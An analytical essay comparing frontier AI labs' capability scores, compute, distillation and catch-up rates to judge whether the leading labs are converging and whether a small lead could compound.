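If limited compute keeps any one lab from running away, the leading labs' models should stay within months of one another. Observers often say that this is happening and that the labs are converging. They may mean that the lead changes often, that the runner-up is close behind the leader, or that all the labs are getting closer together. One of these can be true without the others. For instance, two labs might trade first place every few weeks while the rest fall behind.

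### Who has held first place

The most useful record of leaders comes from the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks into one score. Epoch AI looked back at every model that had the highest score at release. OpenAI's GPT-4 led for 352 days from March 2023, until Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus narrowly beat it in February 2024. Claude 3 Opus was the first of 17 new leaders through June 2026. These models led for a median of about seven weeks, and OpenAI's o1 led the longest of the 17, at 98 days.

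The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* reported this as the lead changing hands 17 times, but a new leading model doesn't always mean a new leading lab. A later edition of Epoch AI's index also has 17 new leading models by June 2026. Nine took first place from another company, and the other eight were OpenAI models replacing other OpenAI models. Going by release dates, OpenAI held first place for about 80% of the period from February 2024 to June 2026, and its longest unbroken lead was seven months, from April to November 2025. Anthropic led for about four months in total and Google for less than six weeks.

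Press accounts suggest that the lead changes more often, because they also reflect revenue and reputation. Axios' *AI's endless game of thrones*, from April 2026, described the lead passing from OpenAI to Google and then to Anthropic since the previous autumn, with OpenAI catching up again. Anthropic never led on the ECI during that period.

### From index points to months

A gap on the index is easier to interpret as time. The best score rose from 150 with GPT-5 in August 2025 to 162.5 with Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, which is about 15 points a year. (Epoch AI's trend since September 2024 is 14.) At that pace

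gap in months = 12 × gap in points / 15

so a lab that is 2 points behind is about 1.6 months behind. The same gap used to be worth more time. Epoch AI found that growth in the best score sped up by 90% in April 2024, and at the earlier pace 2 points would have been about three months.

The table applies the formula to each American lab's best model on the index as of the day GPT-5 came out and as of early August 2026.

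| Lab | Best score, August 2025 | Months behind | Best score, August 2026 | Months behind |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 150.0 | leader | 161.7 | 0.6 |
| SpaceXAI | 146.9 | 2.5 | 153.9 | 6.9 |
| Google DeepMind | 145.8 | 3.3 | 154.6 | 6.3 |
| Anthropic | 144.4 | 4.4 | 162.5 | leader |
| Meta | 133.0 | 13.6 | 154.3 | 6.5 |

In August 2026 the gap between first and second place was too small for the index to measure. Epoch AI's 90% range for Fable 5 runs from 159.3 to 165.8, a width equal to about five months of progress. The order of the top two also differs between editions of the index. In June, ProPakistani reported that Fable 5 had beaten OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro by 161 to 160. The edition Epoch AI used for its record of leaders has GPT-5.5 Pro ahead by 0.3 points, and the later edition has Fable 5 ahead by 0.8.

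The gap has sometimes been much larger. When o1 came out in December 2024, it scored 7.5 points more than the best model from any other lab, equal to six months of progress at the current pace, but Google passed it a little over three months later. When GPT-5.5 Pro came out in April 2026, it was 5.8 points ahead of Anthropic's best model on the index, and Fable 5 closed that gap in seven weeks.

### Whether the whole field is bunching together

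The labs in the table were closer together in 2026 than a year earlier only if Meta is included. Meta gained about seven months on the leader, while Google lost three months and SpaceXAI lost more than four.

Another way to measure a lead is by how long rivals took to catch up. The next table shows how many months each lab took to match five OpenAI models that led the index. A score within half a point counts as a match. "Over" means the lab had not matched the model by early August 2026.

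| OpenAI model | Anthropic | Google DeepMind | SpaceXAI | Meta |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 12 | 14 | 21 | 16 |
| o1 (December 2024) | 5 | 3 | 7 | 16 |
| GPT-5 (August 2025) | 4 | 3 | 6 | 8 |
| GPT-5.2 Pro (December 2025) | 2 | 2 | over 7 | over 7 |
| GPT-5.5 Pro (April 2026) | 2 | over 3 | over 3 | over 3 |

Every lab matched GPT-5 much sooner than it had matched GPT-4, partly because progress sped up. After GPT-5, Anthropic kept up with OpenAI, Google kept up until the spring of 2026, and Meta and SpaceXAI fell further behind.

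These delays are rough estimates. Epoch AI has not scored every model, and its list has nothing from SpaceXAI before December 2024, so the 21-month delay may be too long. Small revisions to the scores can also change a delay by months. In the edition from around June 2026, Meta's Muse Spark, released that April, scores within 0.2 points of GPT-5.2 Pro. Based on that edition, Meta took four months to match GPT-5.2 Pro instead of more than seven.

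### Chinese and open-weight models

Chinese labs have trailed the leading American lab but have sometimes been ahead of others. Epoch AI found that Chinese models had lagged American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, ranging from four to 14. In July 2026 the Chinese lab Moonshot released Kimi K3, which scored 157.3 on the index. OpenAI had passed that level in March, so the lag was about four months. Kimi K3 and Alibaba's Qwen 3.8 Max both scored higher than any model from Google, Meta or SpaceXAI at the time.

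Stanford University's AI Index, an annual survey of the field, found in its 2026 edition that American and Chinese models had traded first place several times, according to Tech Jack Solutions' *Epoch AI Index Shows GPT-5.4 Pro Leads*. In Epoch AI's record, though, every model to hold first place since 2023 has been American. Stanford may have used a different ranking, but the article is a weak source. It puts a Qwen model within three points of GPT-5.4 Pro on the ECI, when the best Qwen model on Epoch AI's list at the end of April was nine points behind.

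Many Chinese models are open-weight, meaning that the developer publishes the model's internal numbers and anyone with enough hardware can run it. *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months* (Edwards and Emberson, 2026) compared open-weight models with closed models, which companies keep on their own servers. From January to May 2026, the best open-weight models were an average of four months behind, compared with three months in an October 2025 analysis. At 15 points a year, the average gap of 8 points would be more than six months, so the estimated lag depends a good deal on the method. The lag also varies by model. GLM-5.2, which the Chinese lab Z.ai released in June, scored 152.0, a level that Google's closed Gemini 3 Pro had passed seven months earlier.

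The gap is larger in some skills than in others. In October 2026, Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3, the best open-weight model on its index of cybersecurity skills, was 6–7 months behind the closed models. An average over many skills can therefore make a lab look close when it is well behind in an important one.

### What makes labs look closer than they are

Most benchmarks have a maximum score, so two models near the maximum get similar scores even if one is much better. Epoch AI models the score on each benchmark as an S-shaped function of the ECI, steep in the middle and flat at the ends. If a 5-point ECI lead means scoring 73% instead of 50% in the middle of one such curve, the same lead over a model that scores 95% means scoring only 98%.

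Leading models already score near the maximum on some well-known tests. In *GPT-6 Astra*, the announcement of its September 2026 model, OpenAI reported scores of 98% on FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of extremely hard mathematics problems, and 100% on ExploitBench, a cybersecurity test. These tests would show little or none of a better model's advantage. The ECI reduces this problem by combining more than 50 benchmarks of varying difficulty, but fewer and fewer of them can distinguish between the leading models.

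Labs can also tune a model to popular tests. Epoch AI thinks this is more likely with distilled models, which learn from a stronger model's outputs. It cites OpenAI's "mini" models, which often do worse on tasks that require a lot of factual knowledge. If a trailing lab relies heavily on distillation, its scores may overstate how well its models handle unfamiliar work.

Everyday use can also hide a gap. In *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*, the blogger Zvi says he thinks Anthropic's strongest public model in November 2026 was not noticeably better for most purposes than its cheaper Claude Opus 5.5. He found the difference in long, complex and difficult tasks. AI research involves many such tasks, so people who judge models by ordinary questions could miss the part of a lead that matters most to whether a lab runs away.

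Public rankings score only the models that outsiders can test. Epoch AI's data list an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic largely kept to itself in the spring of 2026, but give it no score. Anthropic announced Mythos before OpenAI released GPT-5.5 Pro, which appeared to put OpenAI 4.6 months ahead. Fable 5, which followed in June, was the first public model of the same class, according to Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that tests AI models. Unless OpenAI also had something better in private, Anthropic was level with it or slightly ahead in April if Mythos Preview was already about as capable as Fable 5. In that case, the public scores were wrong about the size of the lead and possibly about which lab held it.

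A lab can also release a model but restrict some of its abilities. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes the two as the same underlying model. Anyone can use Fable, which has strong safeguards for cybersecurity and biology, while organisations working in those fields have to apply for Mythos. Tests of Fable may therefore understate what Anthropic can do in both fields.

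### What makes labs look further apart

Labs release models at different times, and this alone can create an apparent lead. Suppose two equally good labs each improve by 15 points a year and release a model every four months. If their releases are two months apart, the lab with the newer model is always 2.5 points ahead, and first place changes hands every two months. If one lab is really a month ahead, first place still alternates, because the other lab's new model is compared with one that is two months old. The better lab would keep first place permanently only if its real lead were longer than two months. Frequent changes at the top are good evidence that no lab has a long lead, but they don't show that the labs are level.

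The wait was even shorter in November 2026. Anthropic released Fable 5.2 on 9 November, and the benchmarks at its launch compared it with GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI had released in September. Eight days after Fable 5.2's release, OpenAI replaced GPT-6 Astra, as it announced in *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*.

Two versions of one lab's model can differ as much as the best models from two labs. GPT-5.5 Pro, which uses more compute for each answer, scored 3 points more than the standard GPT-5.5, equivalent to about 2.4 months of progress. The Pro version led Anthropic's best model on the index in April by 5.8 points, while the standard version led it by only 2.7. Google's newest model on the index in the summer of 2026, Gemini 3.6 Flash, came from its faster and cheaper line, so comparing it with the largest models from OpenAI and Anthropic probably exaggerates Google's lag.

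Labs also choose which comparisons they publish. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026) looked at OpenAI's claim that GPT-6.2 Astra beat Fable 5.2 by 5.5 percentage points on Agents' Last Exam, a test of professional work. Astra ran at its "xhigh" reasoning setting and Fable at its maximum setting. Astra's score covered all 122 tasks, while Fable's covered 113 because the leaderboard left out nine in which a fallback model was used.

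An independent ranking from the same day, Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026), put the two models in the opposite order, with Fable 5.2 first overall and GPT-6.2 Astra second. But GPT-6.2 Astra was ahead in tests of robotics and scientific research workflows, while Fable 5.2 was ahead in physics reasoning and factual knowledge, so which model ranks first depends largely on which tests are included.

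The same problem affects the ECI. In *From Compute Overhang to Compute Crunch*, Newman recalls that nearly all insiders agreed in late 2025 and early 2026 that Anthropic had pulled ahead in the areas that mattered, above all in programming. A forecaster in FutureSearch's *Top Frontier AI Labs and Models in 2026* also thought Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 was probably the best model overall. Yet on the ECI it was about 5 points, or four months, behind GPT-5.2 Pro. If the insiders were right, the ECI didn't reflect Anthropic's lead in programming, the skill that most directly speeds up AI research.

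### Two leaders or three

Newman argued in May 2026 that OpenAI and Anthropic had pulled ahead of the other labs. He thought it impossible to guess which of the two would lead, but expected their competitors to have a very hard time catching up. He wrote that Meta had never produced a leading general-purpose model and that SpaceXAI was losing key staff. He was most surprised that Google had fallen behind, since it had invented much of the underlying technology. In an informal survey of programmers, fewer than 1% preferred Google's Gemini tools, and some of Google DeepMind's own engineers reportedly threatened to leave if they had to give up Claude. He still warned against dismissing Google, given its money, chips and researchers.

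FutureSearch's forecast from the beginning of the year had treated Anthropic, Google and OpenAI as effectively tied on model quality, with Meta and SpaceXAI behind. The ECI supports both descriptions for the time each was written. In February 2026, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro was within two points of the leader. By May, after GPT-5.5 Pro, it was seven points behind.

The July 2026 releases fit Newman's account well. Meta's Muse Spark 1.1, SpaceXAI's Grok 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3.6 Flash all scored about 154, while OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored 161.1 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 scored 161.6. The gap is about seven points, or between five and six months.

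Google closed most of the gap in the autumn. According to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's new Claude Fable and Mythos models deliver momentum ahead of IPO*, Google's Gemini 4 Argon and Gemini 4 Carbon were the leading models until Fable 5.2 came out. Carbon still led after that release on AutomationBench, a test of business tasks, with 53.9% to Fable 5.2's 51.4% and GPT-6 Astra's 41.4%. On a difficult programming test, Carbon scored 61.2%, below Fable 5.2's 69.9% but above the previous Fable.

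Google's Carbon scored 60 on Artificial Analysis's index in November, and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored about 62. OpenAI had gained five points in roughly two and a half months, so at that pace Google was about a month behind. Newman's view that two labs were in the lead was fair for mid-2026, but it was out of date for Google by November.

It has held up better for Meta and SpaceXAI. The models that Artificial Analysis named near the top in November all came from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. But Meta had at least one model that no other lab's model beat on both performance and cost per task. A lab can win customers with such a model even while its best model is months behind.

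## Why the leading labs have stayed close

The argument's last premise is that a leading lab's discoveries reach its rivals before the advantage from them compounds. The record seems to support this, since the best labs have rarely been more than a few months apart for long. Labs could stay close for several reasons besides limited compute, most of which would apply even if compute were plentiful, though many people take the record as evidence that limited compute holds everyone back.

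### What could keep labs close

One possible reason is that the labs have similar amounts of compute. If they also use it about equally well, labs with more compute should be more capable, and a lab with a tenth of the leader's compute should trail by about 11 months.

Ideas may also spread through publications, researchers who change jobs, and the mere knowledge that something can be done. If so, a breakthrough at one lab should appear at others within months, even those with far fewer chips, and more secrecy should widen the gaps between labs.

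Distillation, which means training on a leader's outputs, would leave a different pattern. Labs that rely on it can learn only from models the leader lets people use, so they should keep pace with its public releases rather than its private progress. They should also fall behind when the leader cuts off access.

Labs also buy training data from the same suppliers. Beren's *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be* (2026) says that companies such as Scale, Surge and Mercor earn billions of dollars by paying experts to solve problems and write down their reasoning. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* adds that leading labs pay a premium for the newest datasets and practice tasks, which suppliers often sell more widely and far more cheaply months later. If shared suppliers keep labs close, the labs should improve in the same skills at about the same time, and a lab that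 makes its own data should pull ahead in the skills those data cover.

Finally, returns to compute may diminish for every lab. In the regression by Mertens and colleagues, ten times as much training compute raises a model's MMLU-Pro score from 50% to about 69%, while 1.5 times as much raises it only to 53%. Two labs with quite different amounts of compute can therefore have similar scores. This explains small gaps in scores but not short time lags. A rival needs as much extra compute for the next few points as the leader did, and the time it takes to get that compute still depends on the ratio between the labs' compute.

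All of these explanations predict that the leading labs will stay close, so their closeness alone is weak evidence that limited compute is the cause. Comparing labs with unequal compute is a better test.

### Compute rank against capability rank

The table compares each American lab's estimated compute at the end of 2025 with its best ECI score in early August 2026. The third column gives the lag behind OpenAI that differences in compute alone would produce if effective compute grew 12-fold a year.

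| Lab | Compute (H100e) | Lag behind OpenAI implied by compute | Actual lag behind OpenAI on the ECI |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | none | none |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 0.5 months | 5.7 months |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 1.8 months | 0.6 months ahead |
| Meta | 1.00 million | 2.7 months | 5.9 months |
| SpaceXAI | 0.62 million | 5.0 months | 6.2 months |

The labs' ranking by compute only loosely matches their ranking by capability. Based on compute, Anthropic should have been almost two months behind OpenAI, but it was slightly ahead. Google had nearly as much compute as OpenAI but trailed it by almost six months. If these differences came entirely from how well the labs used their chips, Anthropic got about 1.7 times as much from each chip as OpenAI did, and OpenAI got about three times as much as Google.

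Timing and measurement probably explain some of the mismatch. Google's newest model on the index came from its cheaper line, and by November Google was only about a month behind. Labs also need time to turn new chips into better models. SpaceXAI's lag in the table is close to what its compute at the end of 2025 would predict. Its chip fleet grew quickly in early 2026, but the model it released that summer may have used little of the new capacity.

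Meta is the clearest sign that compute alone is not enough to keep up. It had almost as much compute as Anthropic, and the uncertainty ranges for the two estimates overlap, but its best model was six and a half months behind Anthropic's. *From Compute Overhang to Compute Crunch* attributes Meta's poor results to dysfunction and frequent changes of leadership.

Large amounts of compute may still be necessary for first place. OpenAI, Anthropic or Google held first place for almost all of the period from February 2024 to June 2026, and at the end of 2025 they had the three largest compute fleets. But compute and capability are linked partly because better models bring in money for more compute. Anthropic had less compute than Meta at the end of 2024 and overtook it in 2025, when Anthropic already had better models.

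A lab can beat a competitor that has much more compute. In July 2026, models from Moonshot and Alibaba scored higher than any model from Google, Meta or SpaceXAI, although Chinese labs have far less compute than American ones.

### How much labs keep to themselves

A lab could get more from its chips than its rivals do because it knows things they don't. Mertens and colleagues estimate that company-specific effects explain 14–18% of the differences in performance among the models they studied. These effects are the consistent differences between companies' models that remain after accounting for training compute and release date. They include the effects of good data and careful engineering as well as secret algorithms.

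At the frontier the effect was smaller. The best model was Meta's Llama 2 70B early in the period and OpenAI's GPT-4.5 at the end. In the regression, the difference between the two companies had about the same effect as 2.2 times the compute, or almost four months at 12-fold yearly growth. That would matter in a close race, but it is tiny compared with the nearly 5,000-fold difference in compute between the two models.

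The estimates are too imprecise to show which leading lab has the best methods. For OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, the standard errors are almost as large as the effects themselves. xAI has the highest estimated efficiency of the three, although Epoch AI thinks xAI's Grok 3 and Grok 4 were probably inefficient for their size. The study also left out reasoning models, and adding the ten in the dataset makes frontier progress appear less dependent on scale.

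Efficiency varied even more within companies. After allowing for company and release date, models at the 90th percentile used compute 41 times as efficiently as those at the 10th. Some of these models had narrow purposes, but a difference this large suggests that knowing good methods doesn't guarantee a good result. Mertens and his co-authors also conclude that technology may spread more slowly than people often assume. If so, premise 5 is less secure than the short gaps between labs suggest.

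### How quickly ideas spread

Reasoning models are the best-known example of fast copying. Epoch AI estimates that the Chinese lab DeepSeek trained its reasoning model, R1, with about 4 × 10^24 operations, and speculates that OpenAI's o1 took ten times as many. Epoch also reports a rumour that Anthropic reproduced o1's method within about two weeks of the model's announcement. OpenAI had probably finished o1 some time before announcing it, so the real delay would have been longer.

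Knowing that something works can be almost as useful as knowing how. Epoch compares this to the four-minute mile, because after one lab succeeds, others put serious effort into the same problem. Its other example is AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, which a small academic team came close to reproducing within seven months. The team knew the outline of the design but not the exact architecture, the training objective or the improvements to training. DeepMind published those details on the same day the team published its own system, RoseTTAFold. The missing details mattered a good deal. RoseTTAFold scored about 80% on a standard measure of accuracy, compared with 90% for AlphaFold 2, and used roughly half the compute.

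A rival's success can change what a lab works on. AI Under Heaven's *The Imitation Trap* reports that DeepSeek was considering nuclear fusion and air taxis before ChatGPT came out. Its source thought the company would probably be working on self-driving cars if ChatGPT hadn't come out.

Publications help labs keep up with the leaders less than they used to, because the leading American labs now rarely publish their advances. Chinese labs often do. *Two Loops* (2026), from the USCC, a commission that advises the US Congress on China, links this openness to faster progress among Chinese labs. But American labs can use these published ideas too, so this openness can't explain how Chinese labs keep up with them.

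### Labs with a tenth of the compute

If compute alone determined how close labs are, Chinese labs would be far behind. According to Epoch AI, Anthropic spent about $4.1 billion on research and training compute in 2025, while MiniMax spent $142 million in the first three quarters and Zhipu AI (Z.ai) spent $183 million in the first half. If the two Chinese labs kept spending at those rates all year, Anthropic spent about 22 times as much as MiniMax and 11 times as much as Zhipu. At 12-fold yearly growth, these ratios imply lags of about 15 months for MiniMax and 12 months for Zhipu.

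*Keeping up with the GPTs*, by Epoch AI, examines whether labs in this position can make up for a tenfold disadvantage. It considers three ways: inventing better methods, copying the leaders' and learning from the leaders' models. Each narrows the gap only if it helps the poorer labs more than the richer ones.

Epoch thinks richer labs probably innovate faster than poorer ones, because they have more compute for testing ideas and can pay researchers more. Junior research scientists earn around $350,000 a year at OpenAI and Anthropic, compared with $100,000–200,000 at DeepSeek. Poorer labs do have some reasons to invent more. They have fewer chips, so they have more reason to look for methods that save compute, and a risky idea wastes less compute if it fails, because their training runs are smaller. DeepSeek, for instance, developed a form of reinforcement learning (in which a model practises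 tasks and training strengthens whatever worked) that uses less compute.

Copying saves the cost of discovery, but Epoch doubts that it is worth a factor of ten. It cites an economic study in which a firm's market value rose by only 2–3% when other firms working on similar technology increased their research spending by 10%. Epoch admits that market value is a poor proxy for the quality of a model. More direct evidence is that MiniMax and Zhipu still spend much more on experiments than on final training runs, which would be unnecessary if they could simply copy what works. Copying also helps the richer lab more when a method works best in large training runs, as the transformer does.

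### What distillation is worth

Learning from the leaders' models is the only approach that clearly helps poorer labs more than the leader, since the leader has no stronger model to learn from. DeepSeek showed how well this can work by training Alibaba's Qwen models, which are smaller than R1, on R1's output. The table gives their scores on AIME and MATH, which are sets of competition mathematics problems, and on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions. Active parameters are the parameters a model uses to process each word.

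| Model | Active parameters | AIME | MATH | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 (teacher) | 37 billion | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% |
| Distilled, 32B | 32 billion | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% |
| Distilled, 14B | 14 billion | 69.7% | 93.9% | 59.1% |
| Distilled, 7B | 7 billion | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% |
| Distilled, 1.5B | 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% |

The smallest distilled model kept 86% of R1's score on MATH but less than half of its score on GPQA. According to Epoch AI, the distilled models needed several times less pre-training compute than ordinary models to reach a given score on GPQA, and orders of magnitude less on MATH.

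Distillation seems to produce smaller gains in broader ability. Olmo 3, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, beat the best open models of its size with a sixth of the training text. Distillation was only one of the techniques used, so it accounts for at most a sixfold saving. OpenAI's GPT-5-mini probably has several times fewer parameters than GPT-5, yet people preferred GPT-5 in only about 56% of comparisons. Epoch bases its several-fold estimate on such examples and doubts that distillation could make up for a tenfold shortage of compute.

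Labs don't need much data for distillation. DeepSeek used about 4 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) to distil R1, and MiniMax may have collected 100 billion from Anthropic's Claude. In testimony to the US Senate, Toner (2026) said Anthropic had reported that DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax used over 24,000 accounts for more than 16 million interactions. By September, Anthropic had reported more than 180 million messages to five Chinese firms over five months, according to Hindustan Times' *China increasingly depends on copying American AI*. Anthropic, which wants Congress to ban the practice, produced these counts and decided what to count as distillation.

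Some researchers think distillation matters less than it would appear from these numbers. Beren, who works at the AI company Zyphra, argues that distilled data mostly give a model a starting point, and that the large gains come from reinforcement learning on the model's own attempts. A lab could create that starting point itself, less efficiently, by having its model try each problem many times and training it on the successful answers. DeepSeek trained one version of R1 without any starting examples. Beren thinks the hard part is building varied practice tasks and reliable ways to grade them, which no lab can copy from another model's answers. Chan told a congressional committee that distillation can improve models only to a limited extent and that Chinese labs publish genuine innovations.

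Distillation may also have a larger effect because of reinforcement learning. Hindustan Times reports that American firms now spend more than half of their compute on techniques related to reinforcement learning, up from a twentieth in early 2024. A lab that trains on the answers of a model developed this way gets some of the benefit of that compute without repeating all the trial and error. The distilled Qwen models show that small models can learn skills this way from a larger model that already has them, but not that a lab could reach the frontier by doing so. *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, notes that the result also depends on how much compute the copying lab has to train its model.

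### The lag that compute implies and the lag observed

Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023. Without copying, a tenfold compute gap would imply a lag of about 11 months. To explain the four-month difference, copying would have to help Chinese labs as much as having about 2.3 times the compute, which fits Epoch's several-fold estimate.

ChinaTalk reports a similar calculation, with a larger compute gap, by the Institute for Progress (IFP), an American think tank. IFP estimated that the top American labs have 16 times as much compute as the Chinese labs, even counting chips that the Chinese labs rent abroad. This should produce a lead of about 13 months, and the lead formula gives the same figure at 12-fold yearly growth. IFP estimated, partly from the R1 experiments, that distillation lets the Chinese labs recover 6.5 of those months. 80,000 Hours'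 *China's AI runs on American chips* puts the actual lag at six and a half months, close to the lead that remains.

The agreement is less impressive than it looks, because both the compute gap and the lag are uncertain. ChinaTalk adds two months to the observed lag because American labs often keep their best models private for months, while Chinese labs tend to release theirs quickly. If the true lag is nine months, copying would have to make up for only a factor of 1.5 in compute if the gap is tenfold, or 2.5 if it is 16-fold. Benchmarks may also overstate how capable Chinese models are. And the 16-fold gap is between two groups of labs, while the gap between the best lab in each group also depends on how each group divides its chips.

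The formula also measures something slightly different from the usual estimates. It gives the time a trailing lab still needs to reach today's best model, while published lags usually measure how long ago the leader was at the trailing lab's current level. scaling01 draws this distinction in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* The two measures agree if progress is steady. If progress has just sped up, a trailing lab may need less time to catch up than the published lag suggests.

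A lab with a constant fraction of the leader's compute would stay a steady distance behind if both progressed at the same rate. Copying is therefore not needed to explain why the lag is steady, although the America First Policy Institute's *China’s Campaign to Steal and Sabotage American AI* argues that a steady lag of a few months is a sign of it. The lag is also shorter than the compute gap implies, and this still needs an explanation.

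### Catch-up efficiency

The leading labs may have stayed close partly because the compute needed to match an existing model falls much faster than the usual figures for software progress suggest. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, a December 2025 post from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), measured how quickly the training compute needed to reach a given score fell between 2023 and 2025. For each score, it fitted a line through the models that set a new record for reaching that score with the least compute. The median line fell 16-fold a year, and a weighted average fell about 60-fold. MIRI's overall estimate for the following year was a 20-fold fall, with an 80% range from twofold to 200-fold.

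This rate doesn't apply to a leading lab's own software progress, because the leader can't distil a better model or learn from another lab's success, as a follower can. How long a follower takes to match the leader depends on how fast the required compute falls and how fast the follower's own hardware grows. The table shows how long it takes if that hardware grows fourfold a year.

| Yearly fall in compute needed to match a model | Lag with a tenth of the compute | Lag with a sixteenth |
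|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | 11.1 months | 13.4 months |
| 16-fold | 6.6 months | 8.0 months |
| 20-fold | 6.3 months | 7.6 months |
| 60-fold | 5.0 months | 6.1 months |

The observed lag of about seven months fits the faster rates much better than the threefold rate. If a follower's hardware only doubles each year, as it might under export controls, the lags in the 16-fold row become 8.0 and 9.6 months. These rates already include the gains from distillation, so subtracting those gains would count them twice.

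The measurements behind the rates are rough. Individual trend lines fell by between twofold and 30,000-fold a year, and several passed through only two record-setting models. One commenter suspected that two inefficient models, Llama 3.1-405B and Grok 3, had produced the high average, but withdrew the objection because the average without them was still 44-fold and the median still 16-fold. The commenter still thought 16-fold might be slightly high, because developers may tune later models to the benchmarks. Later models also often reason at length before answering, which moves some of the compute from training to use. Even so, the commenter predicted that the compute needed to match one DeepSeek model would fall almost 13-fold in a year.

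### Tighter access to chips and models

In the autumn of 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI made distillation harder by hiding more of their models' reasoning and improving their detection of large-scale copying. Anthropic said early results showed distillers collecting 90–99% less data, though it expected them to find ways around the new measures. ChinaTalk notes that hiding the reasoning protects programming skills less well, because customers can still see which files a model edits and which tests it runs. Other labs can train on those actions and check the resulting code automatically.

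If distillation had kept Chinese labs close, restricting it should have made them fall further behind. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* reported in November that the gap might grow from between three and six months to as much as nine. The leading Chinese model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 47 on Artificial Analysis's index, compared with 65 for Anthropic's Fable 5.2. At OpenAI's recent pace of about two points a month, gaining 18 points would take nine months. But the US government had also made it harder for Chinese labs to rent chips elsewhere in Asia, and Zhipu reportedly delayed new models because it had fewer chips. Artificial Analysis had also changed its tests, which slightly lowered Chinese scores. It is therefore too early to say how much of the wider gap comes from the restrictions on distillation.

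ByteDance's founder, Zhang Yiming, had already banned his company's AI lab from distilling other companies' models. According to AI Under Heaven, a Chinese news outlet reported that he did so because copying Claude would at best keep closing the gap and would rarely let a lab get ahead. How far distillation can take a follower also depends on which models it can use. ChinaTalk estimates that if American labs held back each new model for an extra six months, Chinese labs would lose roughly six months of access to new models, about as much time as distillation saves them. Premise 5 therefore depends partly on what the leader chooses to release.

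## How a small lead could grow large under limited compute

Suppose two labs progress at the same ordinary pace and one is three months ahead. The leader finishes an AI system that makes its progress six times as fast, and three months later its rival finishes an equally good one. In those three months the leader makes 18 months of ordinary progress, so the gap in ability becomes six times as large. At the 12-fold yearly growth in effective compute used earlier, the leader's advantage in effective compute grows from about 1.9-fold to about 42-fold.

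The gap grew large even though the leader never went faster than six times the ordinary pace, so a ceiling on research speed does not by itself keep the gap small. A lower ceiling only makes it grow less. If software progress speeds up sixfold while hardware keeps growing at its old pace, overall progress is about 3.2 times as fast, and the leader would still be almost ten months of ordinary progress ahead when the rival's system was ready.

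The lead in months, however, has not changed. Once the rival also goes six times as fast, it needs three months to reach the level the leader has just reached, as it did at the start. The leader can run away only if something stops the rival from following the same path. The larger gap in ability could help stop the rival if the leader uses it to win customers and chips that the rival needs.

The result depends heavily on how soon the rival speeds up. The table varies only that delay and keeps the three-month lead and the sixfold speed fixed.

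| Rival speeds up after | Gap at that moment, in months of ordinary progress | Time the rival then needs to reach the leader's level at that moment |
|---|---|---|
| 0 months | 3 | 0.5 months |
| 1 month | 8 | 1.3 months |
| 3 months | 18 | 3 months |
| 6 months | 33 | 5.5 months |
| 12 months | 63 | 10.5 months |

A rival that copies the new system within a month faces a larger gap in ability than before, but it is less than six weeks behind. If the rival has equal hardware and keeps copying each of the leader's discoveries a month after it is made, the leader can't be more than six months of ordinary progress ahead. The gap would stay at its original size only if copying took two weeks.

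### Revenue that buys compute

Anthropic has very quickly turned revenue from better models into compute for the next ones. The revenue figures in the table come from the company's prospectus, as reported in Kahawatungu's *Anthropic S-1 IPO Filing*, and from press reports for the third quarter. Most of the compute figures come from Freedom Bunker's *Anthropic’s Updated S-1* (2026), a secondhand source that credits the Wall Street Journal's reading of a draft.

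| Period | Revenue | Compute and infrastructure | Compute spending per dollar of revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| First half of 2025 | $1.2 billion | $2.3 billion | $2.00 |
| Second half of 2025 | $3.4 billion | $5.0 billion | $1.50 |
| First half of 2026 | $16.3 billion | $9.0 billion | $0.55 |
| Third quarter of 2026 | $16.8 billion | nearly $10 billion | $0.60 |

Anthropic's revenue was only about $0.2 billion in the last quarter of 2024. The company spent more on compute than it earned until the end of 2025, so investors paid for much of its growth. It made its first operating profit in the second quarter of 2026. Between the first half of 2025 and the first half of 2026, revenue grew 14-fold but compute spending grew only about fourfold, partly because labs have to order capacity long in advance.

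Cunningham and colleagues work out when such a loop can sustain accelerating progress on its own:

revenue response × (compute response + data response) > 1

The revenue response is the percentage by which revenue rises when capability rises by 1%. The compute and data responses are the percentages by which capability rises with 1% more training compute and 1% more data. If the compute and data responses add up to 0.2, for example, 1% more capability has to bring in more than 5% more revenue for the loop to sustain an acceleration by itself. The model assumes that compute and data grow in proportion to revenue. It also assumes that the firm's purchases don't push up prices much, which is doubtful when chips are scarce. But revenue also pays for experiments and for running AI researchers, and the strengths of these loops add up, so several loops that are too weak alone could sustain an acceleration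 together.

Rivals can also spend their revenue on chips, so the leader's lead compounds only if an advantage in compute brings a more than proportional advantage in revenue. Suppose the leader has 1.5 times its rival's compute and both spend the same share of their revenue on chips. If the leader's better model earns it twice the rival's revenue, its compute advantage grows towards twofold, which may bring it a still larger share of revenue. If it earns only 1.3 times as much, its compute advantage shrinks.

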